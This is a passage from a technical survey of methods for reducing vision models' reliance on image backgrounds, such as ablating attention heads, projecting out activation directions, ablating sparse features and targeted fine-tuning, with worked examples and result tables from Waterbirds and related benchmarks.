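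Redundancy can also hide a head's effect on the scores. If several heads supply the same signal, and a later layer responds the same way when only one does, removing any one of them changes nothing. In related work on language models, *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues found that a head's role depended on which other heads were active, and that one model could contain several small sets of heads, each sufficient for the same task.

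Some vision transformers are more redundant than others. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers one after another, starting from the last. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy quickly dropped to zero. In models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated, and MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were ablated. Removing a few late heads is therefore more promising in CLIP than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

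One response to redundancy is to search for a good set of heads to suppress instead of scoring heads one by one. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for CLIP models to improve image search. In one model, suppressing the most harmful head raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and suppressing all the individually harmful heads raised it to 82.5%. The full search typically suppressed 30% to 40% of all heads. A similar search on ImageNet examples improved classification accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

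None of these tests targeted backgrounds, and removing attention heads can make a model more accurate without making it rely less on backgrounds. The search can also overfit to the kind of image it uses. In one test, retrieval improved on natural photographs but fell from 17.1% to about 14.5% on images such as code and formulas. An owner who removes heads to reduce background reliance should compare the result with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. They should also check on exemplar pairs that changing the background now changes the scores less.

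## Suppressing background directions and features in the activations

A single attention head can carry information about both the background and the object, so some repairs target a pattern of activations instead of a component. They change the activations at a chosen layer each time the model runs, without changing the weights. The pattern may be a direction or one of the sparse features that a second network finds in the activations.

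### Projecting out a direction

The simplest repair of this kind is P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation), which did badly as a baseline for the repeated rank-one edit. Let $a$ be the activations at the chosen layer, $v$ a vector of length 1 that points towards the misleading feature, and $\bar{z}$ the average activations over pictures without that feature. P-ClArC replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - \bar{z}).$$

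Every picture then has the same value along $v$, the average for pictures without the feature. Components orthogonal to $v$ do not change.

If the chosen layer feeds directly into the final layer, the projection is equivalent to a change of weights. The score for class $c$ becomes

$$w_c \cdot a' + b_c = \big(w_c - (w_c \cdot v)\,v\big)\cdot a + \text{constant},$$

so an owner could get the same result by editing the final layer. The projection offers something new at earlier layers, or when the model applies it to only some pictures.

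In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues write that P-ClArC makes two assumptions. The first is that adding the misleading feature to a picture raises the activation along $v$. The second is that all other features are at right angles to $v$, which they argue is rarely true in real networks.

### What happens when the directions overlap

A small example shows the drawback of suppressing a background direction that overlaps with an object direction. Suppose the background direction is $v = (1, 0)$ and the object direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A waterbird adds $u$ to the activations, a landbird subtracts $u$, a water background adds $v$, and a land background adds nothing. The final layer computes the score $w \cdot a$ from the activations $a$, with $w = (1, 0.25)$, and the model predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

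The projection sets the first coordinate to its average over pictures with land backgrounds. This average is 0 if half of those pictures show waterbirds, but about −0.6 if nearly all show landbirds, as in the Waterbirds training set.

| Picture | Activations | Original score | Projected, balanced average | Projected, unbalanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
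| Waterbird on land | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Landbird on land | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Landbird on water | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

With the balanced average, the background no longer affects the score, and the model correctly classifies the landbird on water. But the edit also removes three quarters of the evidence about the bird. On the same background, the scores of a waterbird and a landbird used to differ by 1.6 and now differ by 0.4, so the model could easily misclassify a small or partly hidden bird. With the unbalanced average, the model calls every bird a landbird.

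Retraining the final layer after the projection would recover most of the lost evidence, because the part of $u$ at right angles to $v$ has length 0.8.

### Removing everything that predicts the background

A background may need more than one direction, and several methods look for all of them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, compared three on Waterbirds:

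- INLP (iterative null-space projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the background, projects out its weight vector, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the background.
- RLACE trains a single projection against a classifier that tries to predict the background.
- LEACE uses a closed formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the background.

The researchers applied each method to the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 and then trained a new linear classifier on the edited features. They varied the share of training pictures in which bird and background match. The table shows test accuracy when this share was 90%, including for their own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE).

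| Method | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 79.7 | 71.8 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 78.6 | 61.1 |
| RLACE | 57.4 | 92.9 | 96.1 | 75.5 | 57.4 |
| JSE | 91.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.8 |

INLP, LEACE and RLACE greatly improved accuracy on both mismatched groups but reduced it on both matched groups. Accuracy on landbirds on land, the largest group in training, fell by between 27 and 41 points. The edited models still rely on the background, but in the opposite direction. After LEACE, for example, moving a landbird from land to water would on average make the model more likely to classify it correctly.

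LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the background, so every linear score must have the same average on land pictures as on water pictures. But most of the land pictures show landbirds, so a score that measured only the bird would have different averages. To make them equal, the score has to count the background against the bird it usually appears with.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Let $s = \pm 1$ be the kind of bird and $b = \pm 1$ the background, each value equally common, with a match in 90% of pictures. The average of $sb$ is then 0.8. A score $s + \beta b$ is uncorrelated with the background only if

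$$0.8 + \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = -0.8.$$

The score's size is only 0.2 when bird and background match, and 1.8 when they don't. Real activations have many more dimensions, so the damage is less extreme, but it follows this pattern. The damage also grows with the correlation between bird and background. LEACE's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% when half of the training pictures matched, 81.0% when 70% matched, and 61.1% when 90% matched.

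An owner could avoid the problem by estimating the directions from pictures with balanced groups, but an owner with such pictures can instead use them to retrain the final layer.

### Estimating both sets of directions together

JSE tries to prevent the damage by estimating the bird's directions along with the background's. It fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the background and one for the bird, and forces their weight vectors to be at right angles:

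$$\min_{w_b,\,w_o} \sum_i \big[\ell_{\text{background}}(w_b; a_i) + \ell_{\text{bird}}(w_o; a_i)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_b \cdot w_o = 0.$$

One pair of vectors is rarely enough, so the method uses two nested loops:

1. Fit both vectors.
2. Set the bird direction aside, fit both again to what remains, and continue until no bird direction is left. The last background direction is then at right angles to every bird direction found.
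3. Remove that background direction for good and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the next candidate no longer counts as a background direction, and train a new final layer on the remaining activations.

A direction counts as background only if it passes two statistical tests. It must predict the background better than always guessing the more common background would, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP applies only the first test, so it can remove a direction that mostly encodes the bird.

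With 90% matching pictures, JSE had a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, about the same as with no correlation. The background drop was 2.3 points for landbirds and −0.9 for waterbirds, so the model had nearly stopped relying on the background. JSE did worse on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% without a correlation to 74.4% at 90%. It also needs labels for both the object and the background.

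### Object directions that include background

JSE protects the directions that predict the bird, but those directions may also contain background. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven networks in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. For each kind of object, they trained a linear classifier to mark where the object appears in a layer's activations, and used the classifier's weight vector as the object's direction. They then pasted test objects onto ten types of background and measured how well the marked area overlapped with the object's true outline.

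The overlap depended on the background. For boats, it was 38% lower in engine rooms and 14% higher near water than on arbitrary backgrounds. For cats, it was 8% higher indoors and 4% lower on open land.

Clutter probably explains part of this effect, rather than a learned association. Almost every object was harder to mark in an engine room, and boats were even easier to mark on fields than near water. The cat result is better evidence of a learned association, because most other objects were harder to mark indoors.

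Replacing the backgrounds in the classifiers' training pictures changed the directions considerably and made them more robust. Even one new background per picture helped.

The same problem can affect a background direction. If an owner estimates a "water" direction from ordinary photographs with and without water, the direction may also include ducks. Bareeva and colleagues compared this method with using exemplar pairs. They added a green box to pictures of artificial birds and recorded how a ResNet-18's activations changed. The direction they estimated from pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the real change, compared with 0.56 for a direction from ordinary training pictures. For light reflections on skin photographs, the figures were 0.62 and 0.47.

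These directions are essentially the difference between the average activations of the two sets of pictures. The weight vector of a trained classifier was a much worse estimate, with similarities of 0.10 and 0.34 even when the researchers trained it on pairs. A classifier only has to separate the two sets, so its weights can point far from the feature's direction.

### Suppressing a direction only when needed

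A projection that runs on every picture removes background information even when it is useful evidence. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of hurdles, which a network can wrongly use to recognise horses. Suppressing the hurdle direction also suppresses stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses.

Their reply is reactive correction, or R-ClArC, which applies the projection only when a condition holds:

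$$a' = \begin{cases} a - v v^{\top}(a - \bar{z}) & \text{if the condition holds,} \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model first runs as usual, and if a given condition holds, its later layers run again on the corrected activations. The condition can be that the model predicted a class linked to the misleading feature, that a separate detector found the feature in the picture, or both. It can also depend on whether the feature influenced the prediction, or on an expert's judgment.

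For the main test, the researchers planted a fault by adding the green box to a third of the training pictures in one of two bird classes and giving those pictures the other class's label. Each cell shows accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the box.

| Network | Unrepaired | Projection on every picture | Projection under both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
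| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

Applying the projection to every picture left ResNet-18 and VGG16 with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each class, exactly equal to those of a model that always gives the same answer. The unbalanced average had the same effect in the example above.

Reactive correction worked very well in ResNet-18. In the other two networks, it preserved accuracy on clean pictures but did not reduce the networks' reliance on the box. The projection had also failed in those networks, so adding the condition only kept the projection from doing harm.

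Results on real skin photographs were similar. Suppressing plasters, marker ink and reflections on every picture lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0% in ResNet-18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% in EfficientNet-B0. With both the predicted-class and detector conditions, accuracy was 83.0% and 84.4%. When the researchers added a reflection to every test picture, using only the predicted-class condition raised accuracy in all three networks, for example from 50.1% to 59.5% in ResNet-18. Requiring the detector as well removed almost all of that gain, probably because the detector missed many of the reflections.

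All of these tests used objects or marks that are absent from most pictures, whereas every picture has a background. On Waterbirds, a condition such as "water is present and the model predicts waterbird" would hold for most waterbirds on water, so the correction would remove the background evidence and any bird evidence that overlaps with it. The condition would also miss waterbirds on land, which need a separate correction for land. Reactive correction is more promising for a model with many classes, where an owner could suppress water for "duck" and keep it for "shipwreck".

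### Ablating sparse features in CLIP

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to reduce overlap. It splits the activations into far more features than the layer has neurons, and only a small share of them are active at once. For activations $x$, it gives

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $n_j$ its direction, $b$ a constant and $\epsilon$ the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Setting one $f_j$ to zero removes that feature and leaves the others in place. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and requires no labels.

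Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on each of the 12 layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 49,152 features. The repair for Waterbirds has four steps:

1. Divide the training pictures into those with water, $D_A$, and those without, $D_{\bar{A}}$.
2. At layer $l$, select every feature whose average activation is higher on $D_A$ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

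$$F^l = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{D_A}[f_j^l] > \mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar{A}}}[f_j^l] + \tau \,\}.$$

3. Set these features to zero and measure accuracy on the validation set.
4. Repeat for thresholds between $10^{-6}$ and 1, separately at every layer.

The researchers chose thresholds using two rules. The strict rule selects the thresholds with the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule favours the worst group and allows accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. As controls, the researchers ablated random features and applied the same search to the layer's original neurons.

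| Ablation | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.43 | 68.81 |
| Sparse features, strict rule, layer 2 | 24.61 | 68.99 |
| Sparse features, relaxed rule, layer 5 | 36.60 | 70.07 |
| Random features, best result | 22.59 | 68.83 |
| Neurons, every layer | 22.43 | 68.81 |

The figures are exact multiples of 1/642, so the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups, almost certainly waterbirds on land. The strict rule corrected 14 of these birds and the relaxed rule 91. Random features made almost no difference, so the selection rule evidently finds features that matter. The neuron control is harder to interpret because accuracy was identical to two decimals at every layer, which suggests the search found no useful threshold and ablated few neurons or none.

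The best of 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder reached an accuracy of 36.6%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. A different type of autoencoder reached only 25.6% at the same layer.

The selection rule may be part of the problem. Joseph and colleagues define it to select features that are more active on water, but for a waterbird on land, the misleading evidence comes from the land. Selecting features for both backgrounds might work better.

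The best layers fit other evidence. Layer 5 is the sixth of 12 (numbering starts at 0), so the edit comes shortly before the depth at which Wang and Lu found that background information has usually spread beyond its original location. On CelebA, where the misleading feature was blond hair, the relaxed rule worked best at layer 9 and raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7%. Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread features such as backgrounds are easiest to separate early, before they mix with others, and that local features are easier to separate later.

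The method also worked better against written words that mislead CLIP. Ablating 495 features in the last layer raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one test set and by 4 to 6 points on two others, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Printed words, like the logos in the rank-one tests, may be easier to isolate than backgrounds.

### Using one picture to repair a whole class

The selection rule of Joseph and colleagues needs many pictures with background labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds a misleading feature from a single picture, with help from a person:

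1. Choose a picture that contains the cue, such as a freight car with graffiti.
2. Start from the class score and work backwards through the layers. At each layer, keep the three sparse features with the largest estimated effect on the features already kept. A gradient estimate like attribution patching supplies these effects.
3. Look at what the remaining features respond to, and identify the misleading one.
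4. Ablate it for every picture of the class.

In the freight-car picture, a late feature for freight cars depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti one layer earlier. The researchers ablated only the graffiti feature.

They repeated this for seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues and tested the result on Spurious ImageNet, which contains photographs of the cue without the object. The mean score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. Ablating one feature per class therefore removed about 34% of the ranking errors, compared with 43% for SpuFix.

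This is a good result for so little data, although the researchers already knew that these classes had a fault. The small drop in overall accuracy is weak evidence that the edit is harmless, because seven classes make up only 0.7% of ImageNet. If the network stopped recognising freight cars altogether, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points.

A newer method finds shortcuts without starting from one picture. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train sparse features that reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks in all later layers. They read the links between features from the learned weights, adjusted for how often two features are active together, and search these links for shortcuts automatically. They report that their repair beats existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds.

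### Finding background features without background labels

The owner of a deployed model may not know which feature is misleading it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for such features using only class labels and the model's own mistakes:

1. Collect the pictures that the model assigns to class $y$, cut them into patches and record the patches' activations in a late layer.
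2. Factor these activations into ten concepts, $A \approx UW^{\top}$, where no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction, and $U$ gives its strength in each patch.
3. For each misclassified picture, move the activations in the direction that reduces the loss, $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$.
4. Check which concepts are active before and after this step.

Suppose $y$ is "waterbird" and most of the missed waterbirds are on land. The correction step will tend to switch on the water concept, which is absent from these pictures. For landbirds on water that the model calls waterbirds, the step will tend to switch it off. The bias score averages the two effects:

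$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false alarm}}\big).$$

$E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed pictures in which the step switches concept $k$ on, and $E_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the net share of false alarms in which it switches $k$ off. If these shares are 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. The repair suppresses every concept with a score above 0.55 and rescales the activations to their original length:

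$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k\,\text{suppressed}} u_k w_k, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{sup}}\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert a_{\text{sup}} \rVert}.$$

Suppressing the selected concepts raised a ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. Overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4%, and accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 69.1% to 77.6%. Given the class sizes, accuracy on both classes must have improved, so the gain can't be explained by the model predicting one class more often. The suppressed concepts mostly showed vegetation or open water, although one foliage concept sometimes included a bird's wing.

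The Waterbirds test relied partly on background labels, because Vitry and colleagues used outlines of the birds to choose the patch size, the number of concepts and the threshold. They reused these settings on CelebA, which makes it a fairer test. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but its standard error was 17.9 points, so it is unclear how much the choice of concepts contributed.

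On coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the misleading clue, the method lowered average worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the pictures used to find the concepts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the colour directions overlapped with digit shape. The method also lowered worst-group accuracy in a network without the fault, from 88.3% to 82.4% in one case and 75.5% in another. A model's owner should therefore confirm that it relies on the background before using this repair.

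The score can also confuse a background feature with an object feature that is hard to see. When a linear final layer follows the chosen layer and there are only two classes, the correction step for a picture of class $y$ is

$$a' - a = d\,(1 - p_y)(w_y - w_{\text{other}}),$$

where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class. The direction is the same for every missed picture of that class. The score therefore picks out concepts that support the class but are absent from its missed pictures and present in its false alarms. Water fits this description if background causes most of the errors. If many waterbirds are missed because they are tiny or half hidden, and the false alarms are landbirds that resemble waterbirds, a concept for webbed feet or bills could fit it too.

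## Retraining a few chosen layers or parameters

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on some labelled pictures. Gradient descent finds the change, so the model's owner doesn't have to work out which features to suppress. But updating every weight from a few hundred pictures can overwrite features that are still useful, so several methods update only part of the network. The simplest, deep feature reweighting (DFR), fits a new final layer.

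### Matching the layer to the shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested which part of a network is best to update. For a network with layers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ and a chosen subset $S$, surgical fine-tuning solves

$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} L_{\text{target}}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$$

and freezes every layer outside $S$. The researchers trained each network on a large dataset, then tuned one block at a time on a small labelled sample from the new conditions. For Waterbirds, the network was a ResNet-50 and the sample had 400 pictures, 100 from each group.

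The best block to tune depended on how the data had changed. Tuning the first block worked best for blur, noise and other damage to the pixels. A middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as vegetables missing from the training data. The final layer worked best when the features stayed the same but their relation to the labels changed. Lee and colleagues put Waterbirds and CelebA in this category.

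The table shows accuracy (%) under the new conditions. Auto-RGN and Auto-SNR are two ways of choosing layers automatically.

| Dataset | What changed | No tuning | All layers | Best block | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Pixels | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Pixels | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| Living-17 | Kinds of object | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
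| Entity-30 | Kinds of object | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 17.3 |
| Waterbirds | Link between background and label | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 78.5 |

The paper calls all these figures averages, but those for Waterbirds and CelebA are almost certainly worst-group accuracies. Half the pictures in a balanced Waterbirds set show birds on their usual background. An unrepaired model gets nearly all of those right, so its average could hardly be as low as 31.7%.

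On Waterbirds, tuning the best block beat tuning the whole network by 1.9 points. Each figure has a standard error of 1.2 points over three runs, so the difference could be noise. The 4-point lead on CelebA is more convincing. Even if the results were tied, tuning the final layer would be preferable because it holds only about 4,000 of the more than 23 million weights in a two-class ResNet-50.

Some background problems don't fit the last category. Lee and colleagues' explanation depends on the network already having the right features and only combining them wrongly. If a model fails because its training images had no snow, its earlier layers may process the whole picture badly, so tuning those layers is also worth trying.

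Tests on two natural shifts support trying several places in the model to tune. With a CLIP model and tissue slides from a new hospital, tuning only the first embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers. With satellite pictures of Africa, tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers. The results also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With a different optimiser, the advantage on the slides shrank to 0.5 points, and tuning all layers on the satellite pictures lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%. In a larger CLIP model, tuning all layers did about as well as tuning any one part.

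### Why updating fewer weights can help

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. If the new inputs are $Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original outputs exactly, but it may be impossible to do so by changing only $v$. If the inputs stay the same but every target is multiplied by $t$, replacing $v$ with $tv$ is enough, but changing only $B$ may not be.

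They also prove that full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning the first layer when data are scarce. A small example shows why. Let $f(x) = v\,(b \cdot x)$, with one number $v$ and three weights $b$. The correct output is 1 for each of the inputs $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Training covered the first two and gave $v = 1$ and $b = (1, 1, 0)$. The fine-tuning sample contains the first and third inputs.

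If only $b$ can change, gradient descent moves it to $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct for all three inputs. If $v$ can change too, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$ constant and ends at $v = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$, with $b \approx (0.84, 1, 0.84)$. The outputs for the two inputs in the sample are then correct, but the output for the second input has risen from 1 to 1.19. Because that input is not in the sample, testing on the sample cannot reveal this side effect.

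Freezing layers also helped networks that adapted without labels. On damaged ImageNet images, continually updating all the weights reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

### Choosing layers automatically

Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Auto-RGN (relative gradient norm) needs only one run. For each set of weights $\theta$ with gradient $g$, it calculates

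$$\mathrm{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the learning rate by them. Weights with relatively large gradients therefore change most. Auto-SNR (signal-to-noise ratio) divides the squared mean of the gradient by its variance and freezes layers that score below a threshold.

Neither criterion is a good choice for background repair. Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets but only tied with it on Waterbirds and CelebA, where tuning only the final layer did better. Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on both. A ResNet-50 has only four blocks and a final layer, so an owner can feasibly try tuning each of the five.

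In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block and then tuned each block in turn. After damage to the third block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.1%, while tuning the first block gave 27.2%. But after damage to the final layer, tuning the third block worked about as well as tuning the final layer (92.0% and 91.8%). As with direct edits, a successful repair doesn't prove that the fault was in the part that the repair changed.

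### Learning where to edit from one failed picture

With a single misclassified picture, an owner can't compare blocks on held-out data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the weights to update. Its training uses ordinary ImageNet pictures and no human labels:

1. Take a picture $x'$ and paste a patch from an unrelated picture onto it at a random place, which gives $x$. This technique is called CutMix. The patches cover between 5% and 33% of the picture.
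2. Feed the vision transformer's features for $x$ to the hypernetwork, which outputs a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each group of weights.
3. Take five gradient steps on the masked weights, so that the prediction for $x$ moves towards the original prediction for $x'$.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the remaining difference while keeping the mask small.

If $\theta$ are the original weights and $\Delta$ is the change after the five steps, the hypernetwork minimises

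$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x';\theta)\,\big\Vert\,p(x;\theta + m \odot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities. Training the hypernetwork for a ViT-B/16 takes about nine hours on one GPU.

To repair an error, the hypernetwork produces a mask for the failed picture, and a threshold turns each value in the mask into 0 or 1. Gradient descent then updates only the weights the mask selects, stopping when the model gives the correct label with high confidence or after 100 steps. The strictest setting tested changes 0.83% of the model's weights.

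The hypernetwork can select weights only in the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10 of the model's 12. The researchers chose these layers by fine-tuning different groups of three on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the model had misclassified as basketballs. Within these layers, the learned masks did much better than random masks of the same size only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the model's weights. Masks for similar errors overlapped far more than masks for different errors, which suggests that the hypernetwork responds to the type of error.

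Its training is only loosely related to background reliance, because a pasted patch leaves most of the original scene in place and may cover part of the object. The final edit also uses only one picture and one label. If the picture shows a waterbird in a forest, gradient descent can correct the answer by making forest count as evidence for "waterbird". The mask doesn't prevent this, because it only limits which weights can change.

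An owner with an exemplar pair could instead train the selected weights to give the same class probabilities for both backgrounds, although Yang, Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They found that averaging the masks from two or three similar failures improved the edits. Using failures with different backgrounds would also make it harder for the model to learn one particular scene.

### Attention heads or MLP blocks

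Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, argue that earlier editing methods focused on MLP blocks because those for language models did. They find that attention modules influence a vision transformer's predictions more strongly than MLP blocks do. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's MLP blocks have little direct effect on its accuracy.

The method identifies the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction, then removes the corresponding features to correct it. It also learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image representation to limit side effects. The paper reports that these edits are better than those of existing methods at correcting similar errors and leaving unrelated predictions unchanged.

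Yang, Huang and colleagues had rejected attention layers because fine-tuning them changed too many unrelated predictions. The two findings are compatible because, if attention influences predictions more strongly, imprecise changes to its weights should do more damage, while removing a few selected features may not. Both methods correct wrong answers, but that doesn't necessarily reduce background reliance.

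### Steering a model towards parts of the object

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, don't restrict training to particular layers. They limit the change with low learning rates and a small dataset of 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. The training signal also indicates where the evidence should be:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
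2. A segmentation model looks for each concept in 30 pictures of the class. The researchers discard concepts that appear in too few of them, which leaves 1,852.
3. The segmentation model marks the remaining concepts in each training picture. Together they form a mask $S$.
4. A method called AttnLRP traces the class score back through the network and gives each patch $p$ a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1.
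5. Fine-tuning raises the relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside.

The loss for the last step is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar{S}|}\sum_{p \in \bar{S}}\log(1-\Phi_p),$$

where $\bar{S}$ is everything outside the mask. A second loss rewards the model for keeping its own predicted class. Without it, ViT-B's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 81.5% to 79.8%.

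The researchers tested four models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks misclassify, and ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects. For classes that were not in the fine-tuning set, average accuracy rose by 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.5 on ObjectNet. It rose about as much for the fine-tuned classes, by 7.3 and 6.1 points, so the models didn't just memorise those 500 classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures changed by less than half a point.

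The benefit of using concepts instead of whole objects is less certain. With ViT-B, concept masks gave 26.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A and object masks gave 24.1%. But concept masks also gave 24.1% in another of the paper's comparisons, so the difference may not be reliable. Concepts helped on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with 82.6% accuracy compared with 80.3% for object masks.

None of these tests changes only the background. On ObjectNet, removing the loss term that penalises relevance outside the mask reduced the 7.2-point accuracy gain by only 0.6 points. The relevance maps overlapped better with the objects after fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because the loss directly rewards that overlap.

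The concept list can also preserve the model's reliance on the background. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow useful context, such as water for "duck". If the list includes "water", the method would train the model to rely on the cue that a Waterbirds repair should suppress, so an owner should read the list before using the method.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

The alternative to all these repairs is to prevent the fault by training on better pictures. Roder and Schweighofer do this with AutoBackSwap:

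1. A person marks the object in a small sample of training pictures, on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in just over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these marks and finds the object in every other training picture.
3. A generative model fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program repeatedly pastes a randomly rotated, scaled and shifted object onto a random background, and the classifier learns to predict the object's label.

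The backgrounds need no labels. The infilling doesn't have to be good, since filling each hole with the average colour of the background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too few patches as bird did much more harm than marking too many.

The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 mismatched training pictures.

| Method | ResNet-50, with | ResNet-50, without | Vision transformer, with | Vision transformer, without |
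|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

AutoBackSwap hardly needs the mismatched pictures because it makes its own. DFR did far worse here than when it earlier repaired a network trained without such pictures. This is probably because the earlier repair fitted the final layer on balanced pictures, while here the fitting set had no mismatched pictures either.

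AutoBackSwap's gains were less consistent on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In the easiest test, it did no better than standard training (88.9% versus 89.1%). In one of the hardest, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, but CLIP reached 79.9% without any training on the task.

### What the extra training costs and gains

| Method | Pictures | Labels | Computation | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
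|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical fine-tuning | 400 | Object and background | One short run per block | 31.7% → 89.9% |
| Hypernetwork edit | One failed picture, plus ordinary pictures to train the hypernetwork | Correct label for the failed picture | About 9 GPU-hours once, then up to 100 steps per edit | Not tested |
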